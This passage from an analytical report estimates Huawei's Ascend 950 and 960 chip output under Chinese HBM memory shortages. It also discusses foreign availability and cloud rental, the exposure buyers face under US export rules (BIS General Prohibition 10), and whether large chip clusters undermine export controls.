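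The estimate for the 950PR may also be too high. Xu described its supply in September as "not very big", which would be odd if Huawei were on course to make 750,000 units in a year. Huawei may have planned to make most of them in the last few months, or production may have been behind plan.

For later years, Epoch AI estimates output in computing power, and Huawei's would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese-made HBM. The same inputs allow a rough count of chips for 2027. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and will start 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 55,000 by the end of 2027. A chip is finished about five months after its memory wafer is started. If the monthly rate rises steadily, and Huawei's share of CXMT's output falls from 75 to 70 per cent as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would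 have about 3.4 times as much Chinese HBM for 2027 as for 2026.

That is enough for about 800,000 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each. But Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in 2027. Its 2025 plan gave that chip 288 gigabytes, so the same memory would supply only about 270,000 of them. Each 960DT would do twice the arithmetic of a 950DT but use three times the memory, so switching would reduce the total computing power Huawei could sell. Smuggled HBM would raise both chip counts, as would the better yields that Epoch AI expects.

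*Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December Huawei asked prospective 960DT customers to supply their own HBM. This would let Huawei sell more chips, but it would not solve the shortage, because customers would have to compete for the same scarce memory.

Peddie also reports that Huawei researchers will present their own HBM design at a chip conference in February. Its connection is 4,096 bits wide, twice the width of HBM4's, the latest standard type. A wider connection can carry the same data with each wire running more slowly, which could help a manufacturer whose memory technology is behind. The design relies on hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of stacked layers directly. Epoch AI notes that YMTC, another Chinese memory company, already uses this method and that China can still import many of the machines for it. But a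 conference paper doesn't show that anyone can make the memory cheaply in large numbers, so the design is unlikely to relieve the shortage in 2027.

### What is left for buyers abroad

Large Chinese customers could buy the entire supply. The 256,000-card cluster and DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips total 416,000, which is more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, if both use the 950DT and don't overlap. The CFi digest of brokers' research also mentions two purchasing rounds by China Mobile for more than 72,000 Ascend cards, at a quoted 11.7 billion yuan. It doesn't list the models, but 72,000 cards would fill 70 SuperPoDs of the size Huawei exhibited.

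Huawei therefore had no plans for full international expansion, according to its summary of Xu's September session. Xu said that demand was very strong in several countries, which he didn't name, and that Huawei was running tests and supplying small volumes there. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) mentioned Malaysia and Egypt as markets Huawei was exploring.

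Gibson's report of a launch in Sandton six weeks later included no such warning. Both accounts could be true, because Huawei could launch the range in South Africa and deliver very little of it. One machine of 1,024 chips would take only about 0.3 per cent of the estimated 950DT supply for 2026, so Huawei could equip a few important customers. Other companies should expect to wait for the Atlas 950, and should get a delivery date and a fixed price in the contract. The Atlas 350 card, which uses the 950PR, is probably the easiest product for Huawei to supply.

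Customers abroad have been able to rent clusters through Huawei Cloud since 30 November, the launch date Huawei set in September. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) described clusters of 1,024 cards at the time. IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026), citing The Register, described demand as especially high in Southeast Asia and the United Arab Emirates. It also reported speculation that Russia, which can't get US AI chips because of sanctions, might benefit.

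A cloud service lets Huawei share a small number of chips among many foreign customers and move capacity back to Chinese ones if necessary. The chips can also stay in China, as they do in the Shantou cluster for foreign customers that ServerNews described. Shantou is about 11,000 kilometres from Johannesburg, so a round trip through fibre would take at least 110 milliseconds. That is acceptable for training or a chatbot, but it is 11 times the limit George set for AI glasses. Customers would also have to check whether they may send personal or confidential data to China.

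### What US rules mean for a buyer

US export rules can apply to a Chinese chip that never enters the United States, because they cover some foreign products made with US software or with equipment based on US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the rules, says in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, dated 13 May 2025, that these products are likely to include advanced AI chips designed by Chinese companies.

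BIS says Huawei probably needed US licences to send its designs to a factory and to receive the finished chips. If it had none, the chips are the product of a violation. General Prohibition 10 then bars anyone who knows about the violation from buying, using, financing, transporting or servicing them, among other things. BIS addresses the warning to companies "in the United States and abroad". Penalties can include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges.

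Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* explains that "knowledge" in these rules includes awareness of a high probability that someone has broken them. By publishing the guidance, BIS made it much harder for a buyer to argue that it had no such awareness.

The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but not the 950. This omission offers little protection, because BIS calls the list illustrative and applies the same reasoning to any Chinese chip above the performance limits for controlled AI chips. When BIS issued the guidance, the main limit was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. At 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, an Ascend 950 scores 8,000. The guidance also covers boards and servers, so buying a complete Atlas machine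 carries the same risk.

BIS tells buyers to confirm with their supplier that the necessary US authorizations exist, both for sending the production technology to the factory and for sending the chips back. A South African buyer could ask Huawei for this confirmation in writing, but may not get it because Huawei has been on the US list of restricted companies since 2019. BIS does promise not to act against anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyse its technical capabilities. The exception refers to individual chips, so a business that wants to test an Atlas server on its own work probably can't rely on it.

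The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the guidance broadly. Its *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* describes restrictions on using, selling, exporting and financing the chips that extend to people outside the US. *Huawei Ascend 910B Export Violation Risk*, a column by the Japanese software vendor TIMEWELL, points out, however, that the guidance interprets an existing rule, which leaves room for legal argument, and that BIS withdrew the words "anywhere in the world" from its original press announcement. The withdrawal softened the announcement, but the guidance still applies to companies abroad.

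Two measures in 2026 changed or clarified the rules for US chips, without making Ascend chips safer to use:

- On 15 January, BIS (2026) began reviewing applications to export certain AI chips to China and Macau case by case. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that officials had previously started from a presumption of denial.
- On 31 May, BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. According to Mondaq, this requirement dates from November 2023.

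The licence requirement in the May guidance may bring Huawei some customers. Unlike a locally owned competitor, the South African subsidiary of a Chinese company can't receive Nvidia's advanced chips unless the exporter has a licence, which makes Ascend more attractive to the subsidiary.

How much risk remains depends on the buyer. A bank that borrows in dollars, runs US software and buys Nvidia chips has much more to lose from US penalties than a small company with no American suppliers. Renting isn't clearly safer than buying, because the prohibition covers using the chips, which a cloud customer arguably does. BIS said it would update its list as needed, so a buyer should check the current version and get legal advice before signing a purchase or rental contract.

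### Do bigger groups of chips defeat the controls?

Some commentators think Huawei's architecture makes the controls much less effective. ChinaTechNews wrote that joining thousands of processors bypasses the restrictions on manufacturing. Thompson (2026), in *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'*, wrote that the coming Ascend 960DT could free China from restrictions on its AI development. The 256,000-card cluster is the best evidence for this view. Its peak 8-bit speed would equal that of about 119,000 Nvidia H100s, more than seven times the number Meta used for Llama 3.1. If the cluster works as planned, a Chinese laboratory could assemble a very large training machine despite the controls.

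The opposing argument is that an interconnect doesn't increase the supply of chips, and every 950DT added to a group needs scarce HBM. As specified in Huawei's and Nvidia's current machines, a 950DT has about 104 gigabytes of HBM per PFLOPS of 8-bit computing, and a Rubin GPU has about 16. Huawei therefore needs more than six times as much memory for the same peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that all the Ascend chips made in 2026 will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's output.

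Better connections could raise the useful share of that power. Yang Chaobin claimed that UnifiedBus raises utilization by what amounts to a factor of 1.75. If every Ascend chip gained that much and Nvidia's chips gained nothing, Huawei's output would still be less than 7 per cent of Nvidia's. So the architecture may help one or two Chinese laboratories train very large models, but it does little to increase the total computing power available in China.

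The objection about wasted memory is weaker for decode, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's chips deliver slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than the mix of chips Nvidia is making in 2026. HBM is therefore not wasted in an Ascend chip that spends its time answering requests. Nvidia should pull ahead on this measure too as Rubin and its successors make up more of its production.

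Another argument against the controls is that they gave Huawei a protected home market. Chinese laboratories that can't get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to improve software for Ascend, and their work makes the next Ascend chip easier to sell. Xu told journalists that Nvidia's share in China was hard to measure, but that Ascend had overtaken it according to Huawei's data. He didn't say whether he was comparing sales, numbers of chips or computing power, or whether he was including chips already in use.

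The claim is plausible for new sales. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two companies were set to dominate the Chinese market as Nvidia retreated. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reported an even stronger forecast from analysts. But the US limits what Nvidia can sell in China, so passing Nvidia there doesn't show that customers would choose Ascend if they could buy either.

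Journalists also asked Xu about calls from US AI companies to slow development. He said Chinese developers need to speed up until they reach a level where they feel the same risks, though he wanted a balance between progress and risk management.

Chinese memory production could weaken the controls considerably by 2030. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, compared with 880,000 in 2026. This would be only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but it could leave Huawei with far more chips to export.
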